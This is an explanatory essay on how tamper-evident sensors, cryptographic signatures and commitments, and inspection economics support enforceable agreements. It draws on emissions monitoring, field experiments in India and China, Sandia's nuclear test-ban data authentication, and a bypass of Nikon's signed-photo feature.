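# Tamper-evident sensors, secure hardware and verifiable computation as a basis for enforceable agreements

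## What it takes to make a claim checkable

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping to it. Weapons inspectors do this by counting warheads, and pollution regulators by reading the monitors on factory chimneys. The two sides usually distrust each other, and the side under inspection often has secrets it is entitled to keep, so the inspector can neither take its word nor look at everything. Technologies that help include sensors that sign their measurements, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and processors that issue a signed report of the software they have loaded (remote attestation). Mathematical proofs can also show that a computation ran correctly, and some reveal nothing else about it (zero-knowledge proofs). Nuclear inspectors and banks have relied on some of these tools for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have published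 a small literature on whether they could also support agreements on how states and companies develop AI.

The *prover* is the party whose conduct is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues took both terms from computer security; arms-control texts call the prover the host and the verifier the monitor or inspector. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may have to play both roles at once in a treaty. They also distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite photography and spying, from cooperative verification, in which the prover tries to show that it is complying. The technologies above are almost entirely cooperative.

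A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to interfere with, like a safe. A *tamper-evident* device may be easy to break into, but the break-in leaves a trace that an inspection will find, like torn foil under the lid of a medicine bottle. Tamper evidence is worthless if nobody inspects the device, which is why Baker and colleagues pair it with random inspections. But the prover often owns the device and can work on it in its own building for as long as it likes, so tamper evidence may be the most a verifier can realistically get.

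### From the chimney to the penalty

One example is the claim that a coal-fired power plant emitted less than X tons of sulphur dioxide today. American plant operators have made claims of roughly this form since the 1990s, under the Acid Rain Program. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the programme and its monitoring rule, Part 75. X depends on how many tradable "allowances" the plant's owner holds. Each allowance permits one ton, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* (2025), and the owner must hold enough to cover the year's total.

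The physical event is gas going up a stack. An operator can cheat at this point by sending some of the gas through a duct with no monitor, without tampering with any later step.

The next component is the sensor. An analyser measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide, and a second instrument measures the gas flow. The analyser must complete a measuring cycle at least every fifteen minutes and be calibrated daily against gas of known concentration. Someone could cheat at this stage by setting the calibration wrong or letting clean air into the sample.

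Software then writes a record for every hour the unit runs. Someone can edit or delete parts of that record or, more subtly, arrange for the monitor to break down on days when emissions are high. The same software calculates total emissions by multiplying each hour's concentration by the flow and a conversion constant, then adding up the hours. Altering the constant could lower every figure by five per cent without making the output look odd.

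The operator sends the figures to the agency within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the agency compares tons emitted with allowances held to decide whether the operator complied. The operator can cheat at this step by claiming an exception to the rule that does not apply. The final step is the consequence. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes an automatic penalty for an owner who has too few allowances, who must also give up future years' allowances to cover the gap. Where penalties are not automatic, the violator can stall, dispute the evidence, or treat the fine as a running cost.

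Part 75 has a rather good answer to the convenient breakdown. Every operating hour must have a number, and where no valid reading exists, eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the current legal text, requires the owner to supply a substitute. The guide explains how the substitute gets harsher as the monitor's record worsens. If the monitor has produced valid data at least 95% of the time and the gap is no longer than a day, the substitute is close to the average of the hours on either side. With availability between 80% and 90%, it is the highest value in the last 720 valid hours. Below 80%, the owner must report the maximum concentration the unit could potentially produce. Plants with pollution controls can use lower figures if they can document that the controls were working, which gives them a reason to forge that documentation. Missing data is therefore worse for the prover than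 most true readings would be. The scheme still leaves a small opening, since a short, well-timed outage in an otherwise clean record carries very little penalty.

Such a rule doesn't help when a reading exists but is false. At the Berkshire Power Plant in Massachusetts, staff biased the emissions monitor between 2009 and 2011 so that it showed less pollution than the plant was producing, and the companies used those readings in their official reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, explained in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering* that the aim was to avoid cutting output or stopping for repairs, and that the technician who did the tampering acted on the orders of senior managers. The companies' fines and payments came to more than $7 million, about $3 million of it for separate false statements about when the plant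 was available to generate. The false readings reached the regulator without anyone needing to alter the record, the arithmetic or the rule.

### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

Cryptography protects the middle of this chain, from when a number leaves the sensor to when the verifier uses it. Four tools provide most of this protection.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a word or a year of emissions data, into 64 hexadecimal digits. A tiny change in the input gives an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an input from its hash unless they could have guessed the input.

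A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of one hour's reading, a whole number between 0 and 999. Anyone can hash all thousand candidates and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator can mix in a long random number r and publish H(r, 412), where H is the hash function and 412 is the reading. This is called a *commitment*. It hides the reading because r is unguessable. It also binds the operator, who can later "open" it only by revealing r and 412, because they cannot feasibly find a different reading that produces the published value.

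Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose using hashes in this way for all data entering or leaving an AI data centre. Devices on the cables would hash the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. If the verifier later challenged a hash, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator must therefore keep the data for as long as it wants to be able to show compliance. The verifier cannot tell whether an operator has lost the data or is hiding it, so an agreement built on commitments needs its own version of the missing-data rule, under which a commitment that the prover cannot open counts against the prover.

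Publishing a separate commitment for each of the 8,760 hours in a year is clumsy. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces them to one value. With four hours it works like this:

- Commit to each reading, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
- Hash these in pairs, giving a = H(h₁, h₂) and b = H(h₃, h₄).
- Hash the results together and publish the root, R = H(a, b).

To show what the reading was in hour three, the operator reveals that reading and its random number, along with h₄ and a. The verifier computes h₃, then b, then R, and compares the result with the published root. The readings for the other three hours stay secret. The saving grows with the size of the tree. For a full year, the operator supplies only 14 hashes alongside the reading, which total less than half a kilobyte.

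A commitment fixes the data but does not show who produced them. To show that, the producer adds a *digital signature*, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the secret key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33, and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the message so that its hash is now 5, the check still gives 4 and fails. Real keys replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, because anyone who can factor that number (33 is 3 times 11) can work out the secret key.

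A valid signature shows only that some holder of the key signed exactly these data. An intruder who has copied the key out of the sensor can produce equally valid signatures. The signature also does not show when the data were signed, so a prover can replay an old clean reading unless the signed data include something fresh, such as a random number the verifier has just sent. Nor does it show whether the prover withheld other readings or whether the signed reading is true. If the Berkshire monitor had signed its output, every false reading would have passed the check.

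*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) rightly distinguishes two related sets of measures. The first gives confidence that the monitoring equipment, both hardware and software, reports accurately. The second gives assurance that the data came from that equipment in the agreed time window and that nobody changed them afterwards. Signatures and hashes belong to the second set. Confidence in the equipment has to come from physical measures such as calibration, seals and inspection.

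### Four questions for the verifier

The claim so far has concerned one known chimney, but an agreement covers more than that. Baker and colleagues started from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA asks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and Baker and colleagues split each of these questions in two. They wrote the resulting four questions for large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, but the questions apply equally well to a power plant.

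1. *Is the evidence genuine?* The prover may have made a false declaration. The reported tons may not be what left the stack, or an AI model may not have come from the training run its developer described.
2. *Does the declared activity comply?* A declaration can be truthful and still describe a violation, in the hope that the verifier overlooks it. An AI developer might openly list training data that the agreement forbids.
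3. *Did anything undeclared run on known equipment?* A registered data centre may do the declared work by day and something else by night.
4. *Is there unknown equipment?* Conduct at sites or on devices that the prover never reported is *undeclared activity* in the full sense, and no check of declared items, however rigorous, can reveal it.

If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, the prover must be complying. The framework is mainly useful for reasoning about weak points, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the way with the lowest risk. Suppose a verification scheme would catch a violation with probability 0.99 on the first question, 0.95 on the second, 0.9 on the third and 0.2 on the fourth. The probability of catching a cheating prover is then about 0.2, and money spent raising the 0.99 to 0.999 is wasted.

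The rule is only approximate. The easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive, as building a secret data centre surely is, and the expense raises the effective deterrent on the fourth question. A prover can also split a violation between a little unreported work at a known site and a little more at a hidden one, each too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest building in a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

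### Firms, groups and states

Those probabilities mean little unless we know who is trying to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property of a device, and sorts adversaries into three classes. The devices are AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, fitted with circuits that count computations or enforce a licence.

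A firm trying to escape fees or reporting duties will mostly attack the logic, by modifying the chip's built-in software, disguising its workload or looking for a bug in the licence check. Chips that start only if their software carries a valid signature can prevent much of this, and some high-end accelerators already have that feature.

A well-funded non-state group, working where the police will not interfere, can mount stronger attacks with laboratory equipment that anyone can buy. It can briefly drop the supply voltage while the chip checks its licence, causing the check to malfunction. It can also record the chip's power consumption over many signing operations and infer the secret key from the pattern. Signed software does not prevent either attack, because neither changes the software. Defences exist, but they take up chip area and power, and Ansari doubts that some of the published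 designs have set aside enough of either.

In a specialised laboratory, a state's engineers can also strip the packaging from a chip, probe the wires inside and re-route them with a focused ion beam. Ansari does not expect any affordable chip to withstand this, but argues that nobody can do it to thousands of chips one at a time. The standard for protection against a state should therefore be that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find later. Against firms and groups, it is enough that breaking the protection costs more than complying.

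The scheme is sensible for chips in bulk, but it suits single instruments less well. An AI training run needs thousands of accelerators, whereas a treaty may depend on one radiation detector in one room, and a state that has to defeat only that detector doesn't need a method that scales. Berkshire is also a problem for the bottom of the ladder, because the companies there were ordinary commercial actors and they attacked the physical measurement using only a technician who had access to the monitor. Ansari regards the supply chain as the more serious danger, because a state that plants a hidden flaw during design or manufacture compromises a whole production run at once. Tamper evidence won't reveal such a flaw, since an inspector who later examines the chips will find them exactly as they left the factory.

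## How cheaper checking changes which agreements hold

Ansari asks only that firms and groups find cheating more expensive than complying, which depends on economics as much as engineering. The cost of checking affects whether two parties make an agreement at all and, later, whether they keep it.

### Deals that nobody signs

Suppose smoke from a factory does 100 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost the factory 70. The laundry could pay the factory 85 to run one, which would leave each of them 15 better off. The economist Ronald Coase used a smoky factory as the first example in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), and argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would find such a deal whoever held the legal right. But the parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping it. Economists call the costs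 of doing this *transaction costs*. If the laundry must spend more than 30 a year to be sure the filter is running, no payment can leave both sides better off, and the smoke continues.

In 1979 Robert Townsend worked out what contracts look like when one side sees the outcome for free and the other has to pay to see it, a problem known as *costly state verification*. Take a borrower whose project may yield anything from 0 to 100, all amounts being equally likely. Only the borrower sees the yield, and a borrower who could simply report it would always plead poverty. If checks cannot be random, the best contract turns out to be ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum D, and the lender pays c to examine the books only if the borrower pays less, in which case the lender takes whatever is there. (Townsend noted that random checks can do better still.) On average the lender receives

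D − D²/200 − cD/100.

Raising D brings in more from good projects but also causes more defaults and examinations, so the lender's receipts reach a maximum of (100 − c)²/200.

Say the project needs a loan of 40 and yields 50 on average, so it is worth doing. If an examination costs 20, the lender can expect at most 32 back, so nobody lends. If an examination costs 2, the borrower is just as willing to lie, but the lender can break even by asking for about 58, and the project goes ahead.

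*Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), a prospectus from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, makes a far more ambitious version of this argument. ARIA credits encryption and digital signatures with enabling a digital economy worth £24 trillion, but notes that these tools do not extend to the physical world. Physical dealings, such as printing a medicine from an online file, therefore risk a "trust overhead" that makes them slower, costlier and less certain, or prevents them altogether. A later programme document, *Scaling Trust*, uses Coase's term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. ARIA expects AI agents to cut these costs by bargaining and checking on their owners' behalf. The agents would use secure hardware where the stakes are low, and cryptography with stronger guarantees where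 the stakes justify the expense.

The argument is Coase's and is sound as far as it goes, but ARIA doesn't estimate how large the overhead is. The £24 trillion figure is the size of the digital economy, not the part of it that would disappear without signatures. ARIA also leaves several things for others to fund, including regulation, devices that bind agents to their promises, and ways to identify an agent so that a victim has some recourse. These are largely the parts that would penalize an agent caught cheating.

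### How often a verifier has to look

Suppose a prover gains g from a breach that goes undetected, and ends up worse off by F if the verifier detects it. If the verifier detects breaches with probability p, a prover who breaches can expect (1 − p)g − pF, while one who complies gets nothing. Breaching stops being worthwhile when the first figure is zero or less, which rearranges to

p ≥ g/(g + F).

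With g = 10 and F = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A verifier who would catch one breach in five has done enough to deter a prover who cares only about the average result. (The condition leaves out false alarms, which make complying less attractive.)

So far p has been a given, but in practice the verifier chooses how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. Game theorists model this choice with the *inspection game*. In the version below, an inspection costs c = 20 and always detects any breach. Catching a breach is worth B = 100 to the verifier because it averts harm of that size.

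| | Prover complies | Prover breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | verifier −20, prover 0 | verifier −20, prover −40 |
| **Verifier stays away** | verifier 0, prover 0 | verifier −100, prover +10 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the verifier always inspects, the prover complies, so the verifier has no reason to keep inspecting. Once it stops, the prover starts to breach. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The verifier has nothing to gain when the 20 it spends on an inspection equals the harm it expects if it doesn't inspect, which is 100 times the breach rate. The breach rate is therefore c/B, or 20%. The prover has nothing to gain when the inspection rate equals the deterrence threshold, which is also 20% here, but only because of the numbers chosen.

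Now suppose a new sensor cuts the cost of an inspection from 20 to 2. The breach rate falls to 2/100, or 2%. The verifier inspects no more often than before, but provers breach less because even a small rise in breaches would now make extra inspections worthwhile.

A larger penalty reduces inspections rather than breaches, as the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 using the example of police and speeding drivers. If F rises from 40 to 90, the deterrence threshold falls to 10% and the verifier halves its inspections. The breach rate stays at 20% because neither c nor B has changed. If provers breached less often, inspections would cost more than they saved, the verifier would stop inspecting, and breaching would become worthwhile again. The verifier is no better off, because it loses as much from missed breaches as it saves on inspections.

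This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the verifier cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. If a law or a published lottery commits it to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, whatever it expects to find, provers comply and the verifier spends about 4 per period instead of losing 20. A larger penalty then helps, because at F = 90 the verifier needs only half as many inspections. A sensor that reports every hour is such a commitment, because nobody has to decide each time whether looking is worth the money, though somebody still has to act on the readings.

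The verifier's gain from catching a breach must also not depend on the penalty. If the verifier keeps the fines, higher fines give it more reason to inspect, so breaches fall. If each inspection finds only half the breaches, the equilibrium breach rate doubles to 40%, and if it finds fewer than one in five, even constant inspection won't deter breaches. If a prover who is caught still gains from the breach, F is negative and no amount of checking helps.

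### Cameras in Rajasthan, monitors in China

In September 2003 Seva Mandir, an Indian charity that runs one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. Heavy tape covered the cameras' buttons and a seal would show interference, so the date function is more accurately described as tamper-evident than as tamper-proof, the term used in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011). A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and heard the usual warning that they could lose their jobs for absence.

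The researchers measured absence through unannounced visits, independently of the cameras. Over 30 months, it averaged 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Few teachers managed to cheat. Camera data was available for the same day as a visit in 1,337 cases, and in only 54 of these, the teacher was missing at the visit but appeared in photographs taken before and after it.

No school had cameras without the new pay rule, so the experiment cannot directly separate their effects on attendance. But the pay rule allows an indirect test. A teacher who has worked only five days by the 21st of the month can no longer earn a bonus, and has no financial reason to turn up until the count restarts on the 1st. Attendance among such teachers jumped at the start of the next month, but not among teachers who had already passed ten days. The cameras were running the whole time, so the pay rule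 must have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues also built a model of attendance from the camera schools' data and set the bonus to zero. Their preferred version predicted 12.9 days' work a month, exactly the comparison teachers' figure, which suggests that the cameras alone had no effect. This match deserves less weight than the jump because it depends on the choice of model, and the simplest version predicted 1.31 days. The conclusion is still plausible because Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study, even though some teachers with cameras recorded no attendance for whole months.

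In China, automatic reporting by itself made air-quality reports more accurate. Local officials' promotions depended partly on pollution figures that their own bureaus collected and submitted without outside checks. From about 2012 the central government connected existing instruments to a system that sent it the readings in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the figures just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite estimates showed no such jump, so the earlier reports had been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, though this may be partly because the government was publicising air pollution at the same time.

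The comparison shows that automation made the reports more truthful, not that the air became cleaner. Some cities kept interfering with the sensors, so in 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run the stations and paid them directly, to prevent the cities from influencing them. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that the cities then began buying other things from those firms. The probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The whole effect came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

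After such a contract, reported pollution fell while the satellite readings did not change. The paper roughly estimates that, in those cities, the deals cancelled between 65% and 130% of what the reform had achieved. In the terms of the inspection game, the inspected party could buy a lower probability of detection. Anyone estimating the cost of a verification scheme should therefore ask what it would cost to buy off the monitor, as well as what it costs to run it.

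### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat had a cruder version of the same problem, because polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a replacement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned half of a sample of 473 plants to new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors whose figures matched these rechecks earned more. Everyone knew the 20% rate in advance,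 so the inspector had committed to checking.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules made false passes 80% less likely. Pollution from the plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most, though the study has some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Nobody raised the penalties on the plants. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it reserved its harshest measures for plants far above the limit. Better evidence made that threat more believable, and the plants most exposed to it cut their pollution most.

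### When nobody will punish

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that cheap monitoring solves the wrong problem, because most agreements fail when nobody has the power or political will to act on breaches that are already visible. The best evidence for this view comes from Surat, a textile city in Gujarat, where the state regulator ordered factories to fit continuous particulate monitors to their chimneys.

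Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, randomly chose which plants would connect their monitors to the regulator first. By the end of the trial, about 97% of these plants were sending data and none in the comparison group were, but the researchers found no difference in emissions. The regulator could not penalise plants on the basis of the monitor data. It could only send warnings, call a meeting and, if a plant stayed among the five worst for four weeks, visit to take a sample by hand. The trial isn't conclusive, since 40% of the comparison plants had also installed monitors, which may have affected their behaviour. It was also designed to detect a fall of about 20%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

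The regulator then added financial penalties. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which all 318 plants had to have monitors, and 162 of them, chosen at random, also had to hold a tradable permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted. Each of the 162 paid a deposit in advance, 200,000 rupees for most, from which the regulator deducted 200 rupees for every kilogram without a permit. The regulator showed that it meant to enforce the rule by fining a couple of plants in the first period. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time and emitted 20% to 30% less than the others.

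The deterrence condition helps to explain the high compliance. Bids for permits averaged about 13 rupees per kilogram in the first period. A plant that skipped a permit saved about 13 rupees and risked a fine of 200, so a detection probability of between 6% and 7% would have been enough to deter it. The monitors ran continuously and came with harsh substitute values for missing data, so the actual probability was presumably much higher. Penalties may not explain the whole fall in emissions, because the market also let plants trade and the regulator tightened the overall cap over time. But plants in both groups had monitors, so monitors alone can't explain the fall.

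The sceptic is right about agreements that carry no penalty for a detected breach. With F = 0, the threshold g/(g + F) is 100%, and a prover who escapes detection even occasionally gains on average by cheating. In 2014 India's central pollution board ordered large plants in 17 industries across the country to install similar monitors, but Greenstone and colleagues report that regulators largely do not use the data for enforcement.

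But the objection is weaker where a penalty exists but is small. By the deterrence condition, a verifier who has probability p of detecting a breach worth g needs a penalty F ≥ g(1 − p)/p. For a breach worth 10, a verifier who catches 20% of breaches needs a penalty of 40, while one who catches 90% needs a penalty of about 1.1. Cheap checking is therefore most valuable to parties who can impose only small penalties. States are often in this position, since the worst that one can do to another may be to stop complying itself.

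The will to punish also depends partly on the evidence. Gujarat's regulator hardly looked at the old audits because it believed they were false, but its own inspections of the same plants led to thousands of recorded actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off the power. In Surat, the permit market could not have started without monitors that measured each plant's total emissions, so installing them was a necessary step even though it changed nothing at first. A party deciding whether to pay for better sensors can check whether recent breaches that everybody knew about brought penalties. If they did, better evidence will probably change behaviour. Otherwise, the rules on consequences need attention first.

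## Sensors that sign their measurements

The regulator could visit the monitors in Surat whenever it liked. In arms control, a sensor may have to operate in a foreign country to check on that country's government. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began working on this problem in the early 1970s. They wanted to use unattended seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to check compliance with a ban on underground nuclear tests.

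Distant stations miss small explosions, and a state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a network needs stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart to catch such tests, so in a large country some have to be inside the border. The verifier then fears that the prover will replace the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day, while the prover fears that the station is also sending out military secrets. Encrypting the data would protect the verifier, but the prover could no longer read what was leaving its territory.

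### One key, two keys, several keys

Sandia's engineers left the seismic data readable and added a check value, called an "authentication word", which the station computed from each one-second block of data and a secret key. The station sent each block with its word. The prover could read the data immediately but could not alter a block and produce a matching word. The authentication circuits sat down the borehole beside the seismometers, and any attempt to raise them destroyed the keys. The key changed automatically from time to time, and the station stored enough keys for several years.

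If the same secret key both makes and checks the word, the prover cannot tell whether the word is a check value or a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician who spent years on this problem, explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) that the verifier can hand over each key after the message has been sent, but the prover has to trust the verifier until then. Handing over the key earlier would let the prover forge messages.

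Public-key cryptography removes the wait. In Simmons's example, the station adds 16 zeroes to a 48-bit measurement and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The prover already has the matching decryption key, so it can open each message before letting it out and see that it contains the measurement, the zeroes and nothing else. It cannot encrypt, so it could forge a message only by guessing one that happens to decrypt to something ending in 16 zeroes. One guess in 65,536 succeeds. (A real system needs far more zeroes, because the prover can use the decryption key to test guesses in private.)

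But the verifier can still cheat. Its engineers installed the secret key, so it could sign a recording of an explosion that never happened. If it took a genuine recording to an international court, the prover could reply that the verifier had made it up, and the judges would have no way to tell whether it had.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by putting two or more authentication channels in series. With modern signatures and a third state as arbiter, the scheme would work like this:

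1. Each of the three states builds a signing module, keeps its secret key to itself and publishes the public key. All three modules go into the station, and each has its own connection to the seismometer.
2. The verifier's module signs a block of data and passes it on.
3. The prover's module checks that the block matches what it received from the seismometer, then signs the data and the verifier's signature together. The arbiter's module does the same with the whole bundle.
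4. The station sends the data in readable form with the three signatures, which anyone can check with the public keys.

Forging a recording now takes all three secret keys. The verifier, the prover and the arbiter can each rely on the data even if they think the other two modules are worthless, because nobody else has their key. A prover who published its own key to cast doubt on an embarrassing recording would gain little, since the other two keys would still be secret. If the verifier brings the arbiter a recording with three valid signatures, the arbiter knows that the verifier did not make it alone.

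Simmons (1983), in *Verification of Treaty Compliance*, had already called a version of this design the "fourth, and hopefully final, iteration". By 1988 Simmons considered the technical solution complete, but only if the measuring system itself is sound and cheaters can only manipulate the data afterwards.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Plans for its International Monitoring System include 337 installations around the world to detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. Member states share the data. Authenticating the data with a single shared key would have been useless, because any state that could check a message could also have forged one.

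Sandia had already worked on suitable hardware. Draelos's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* described a module that used the US government's Digital Signature Standard. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* then showed that signing hardware worked both in a new system and when added to an old one. By the time of *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, authentication had become a condition for certifying a station. The radionuclide stations came after the seismic ones, and they needed a different format because they send their data by email.

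Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the finished system. A security token at the station generates the key pair. The operator sends the public key to a certificate authority, which issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that this key belongs to this station. The station signs each frame of data, and the International Data Centre in Vienna and the member states' own centres check the signature. When detecting events, the Vienna centre excludes data whose signatures fail. Commands to the station, such as an order to calibrate, also need signatures, and a revocation list shows when each certificate was valid. Station operators still work this way. In April 2026 the treaty's own organisation, the CTBTO, ran a course for them on generating keys and installing certificates, *Technical Training for PKI Operators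 for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

In this system the keys belong to stations, rather than to parties as in Simmons's design. That is more practical with well over a hundred parties, but whoever runs the certificate authority could certify a false key. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an unnamed international monitoring organisation handled the same problem from 1999. The system's designers wanted no single person to control any part of it. They considered threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key into shares so that signing requires, say, any three of five holders to cooperate. No practical version existed for the signature standard that several governments preferred, so the designers settled for an administrative rule that several people had to approve each certificate request before the authority would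 act on it.

Some underground detectors could not produce a standard request, so observers at the site had to obtain the raw public key, verify it and send it to the key centre themselves. The rule gives weaker protection than Simmons's scheme, because enough officials acting together could certify a false key, but it works for any number of states.

Universities and earthquake agencies run many seismometers outside the treaty's system, often with much weaker protection. After a security incident at one of their stations, Michael Samios of the National Observatory of Athens and colleagues attacked several brands of seismic and satellite-positioning equipment used in their own networks. *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (Seismological Society of America, 2021) reports that they found unencrypted data and weak logins, obtained some usernames and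 passwords, and disabled devices. They also intercepted data sent over SeedLink, a protocol many seismologists use, and in a follow-up laboratory test they altered the waveforms in transit.

Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* contrasts these devices with the treaty organisation's stations, which send their data over encrypted links. Link encryption protects data only in transit, but a signature stays with the file, so someone can check the data years later.

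The problem continued after 2021. In *Güralp Systems FMUS Series and MIN Series Devices (Update A)* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that every version of two series of seismic devices accepted commands without a login, so an intruder could manipulate their data. These are not the Güralp models in the treaty organisation's training course. CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and knew of no attacks. The manufacturer had not responded to the agency. Such flaws matter for a test ban because outside networks are one of the few independent checks on the official network.

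### Inside a signing sensor

Sandia now builds small monitors, including door switches, motion detectors and cameras, to watch stored items. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives three rules for them: the device signs all data at the source, every message includes a counter that goes up, and the enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering.

Signing at the source leaves no unprotected wire between the sensor and the signer, but a small, often battery-powered device then has to do the computation. Public-key signatures take much more computation than shared-key codes, so Brotz's group designed its own fast, low-power signature processor. For the tablets that test-ban inspectors carry, Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* recommends shared-key codes for bulk data and signatures for critical evidence, because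 only a signature prevents the sender from later denying having sent it.

The counter lets the verifier detect replays. A verifier that has received messages 1 to 500 will reject another message numbered 412. If message 503 arrives right after 501, the verifier also knows that 502 is missing. The counter does not help if the prover withholds every message after a certain point, so the sensor should report at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened.

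A prover who can reset a sensor's clock, or feed the sensor a false GPS signal, can get properly signed readings with the wrong timestamp. The verifier can get around this by establishing the earliest and latest times at which the signed data could have been produced. A fresh random number in the data shows that the sensor signed them after the number was generated. If an outside timestamping service then signs a hash of the data, they must have existed by that time.

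Outside timestamps also make revocation effective against backdated readings. Suppose someone steals a key on 1 June and the verifier revokes the certificate from that date. The thief can still sign a false reading and date it 15 May. If the agreement requires an outside timestamp, the verifier rejects the reading, because the thief cannot get a May timestamp in June.

### Cameras that sign photographs

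The public can now buy cameras that sign their pictures. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed records of where an image came from. The camera hashes the picture, adds facts such as the time and the camera model, signs the result and attaches its certificate. Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023. Editing software can add its own signed entries to the record. Anyone can strip the record from a file, and most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake.

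Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks a user, Adam Horshack, bypassed it using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which overlays one picture on another. He copied a picture with no C2PA record onto the memory card and used it as one of the exposures, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. The method also worked with an AI-generated picture. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

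The camera's software had signed pixels that did not come from the camera's sensor. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Revoking the certificates also withdrew trust from genuine photographs taken with the same cameras. New certificates alone would not have fixed the fault without a software change to stop the camera from signing imported pixels.

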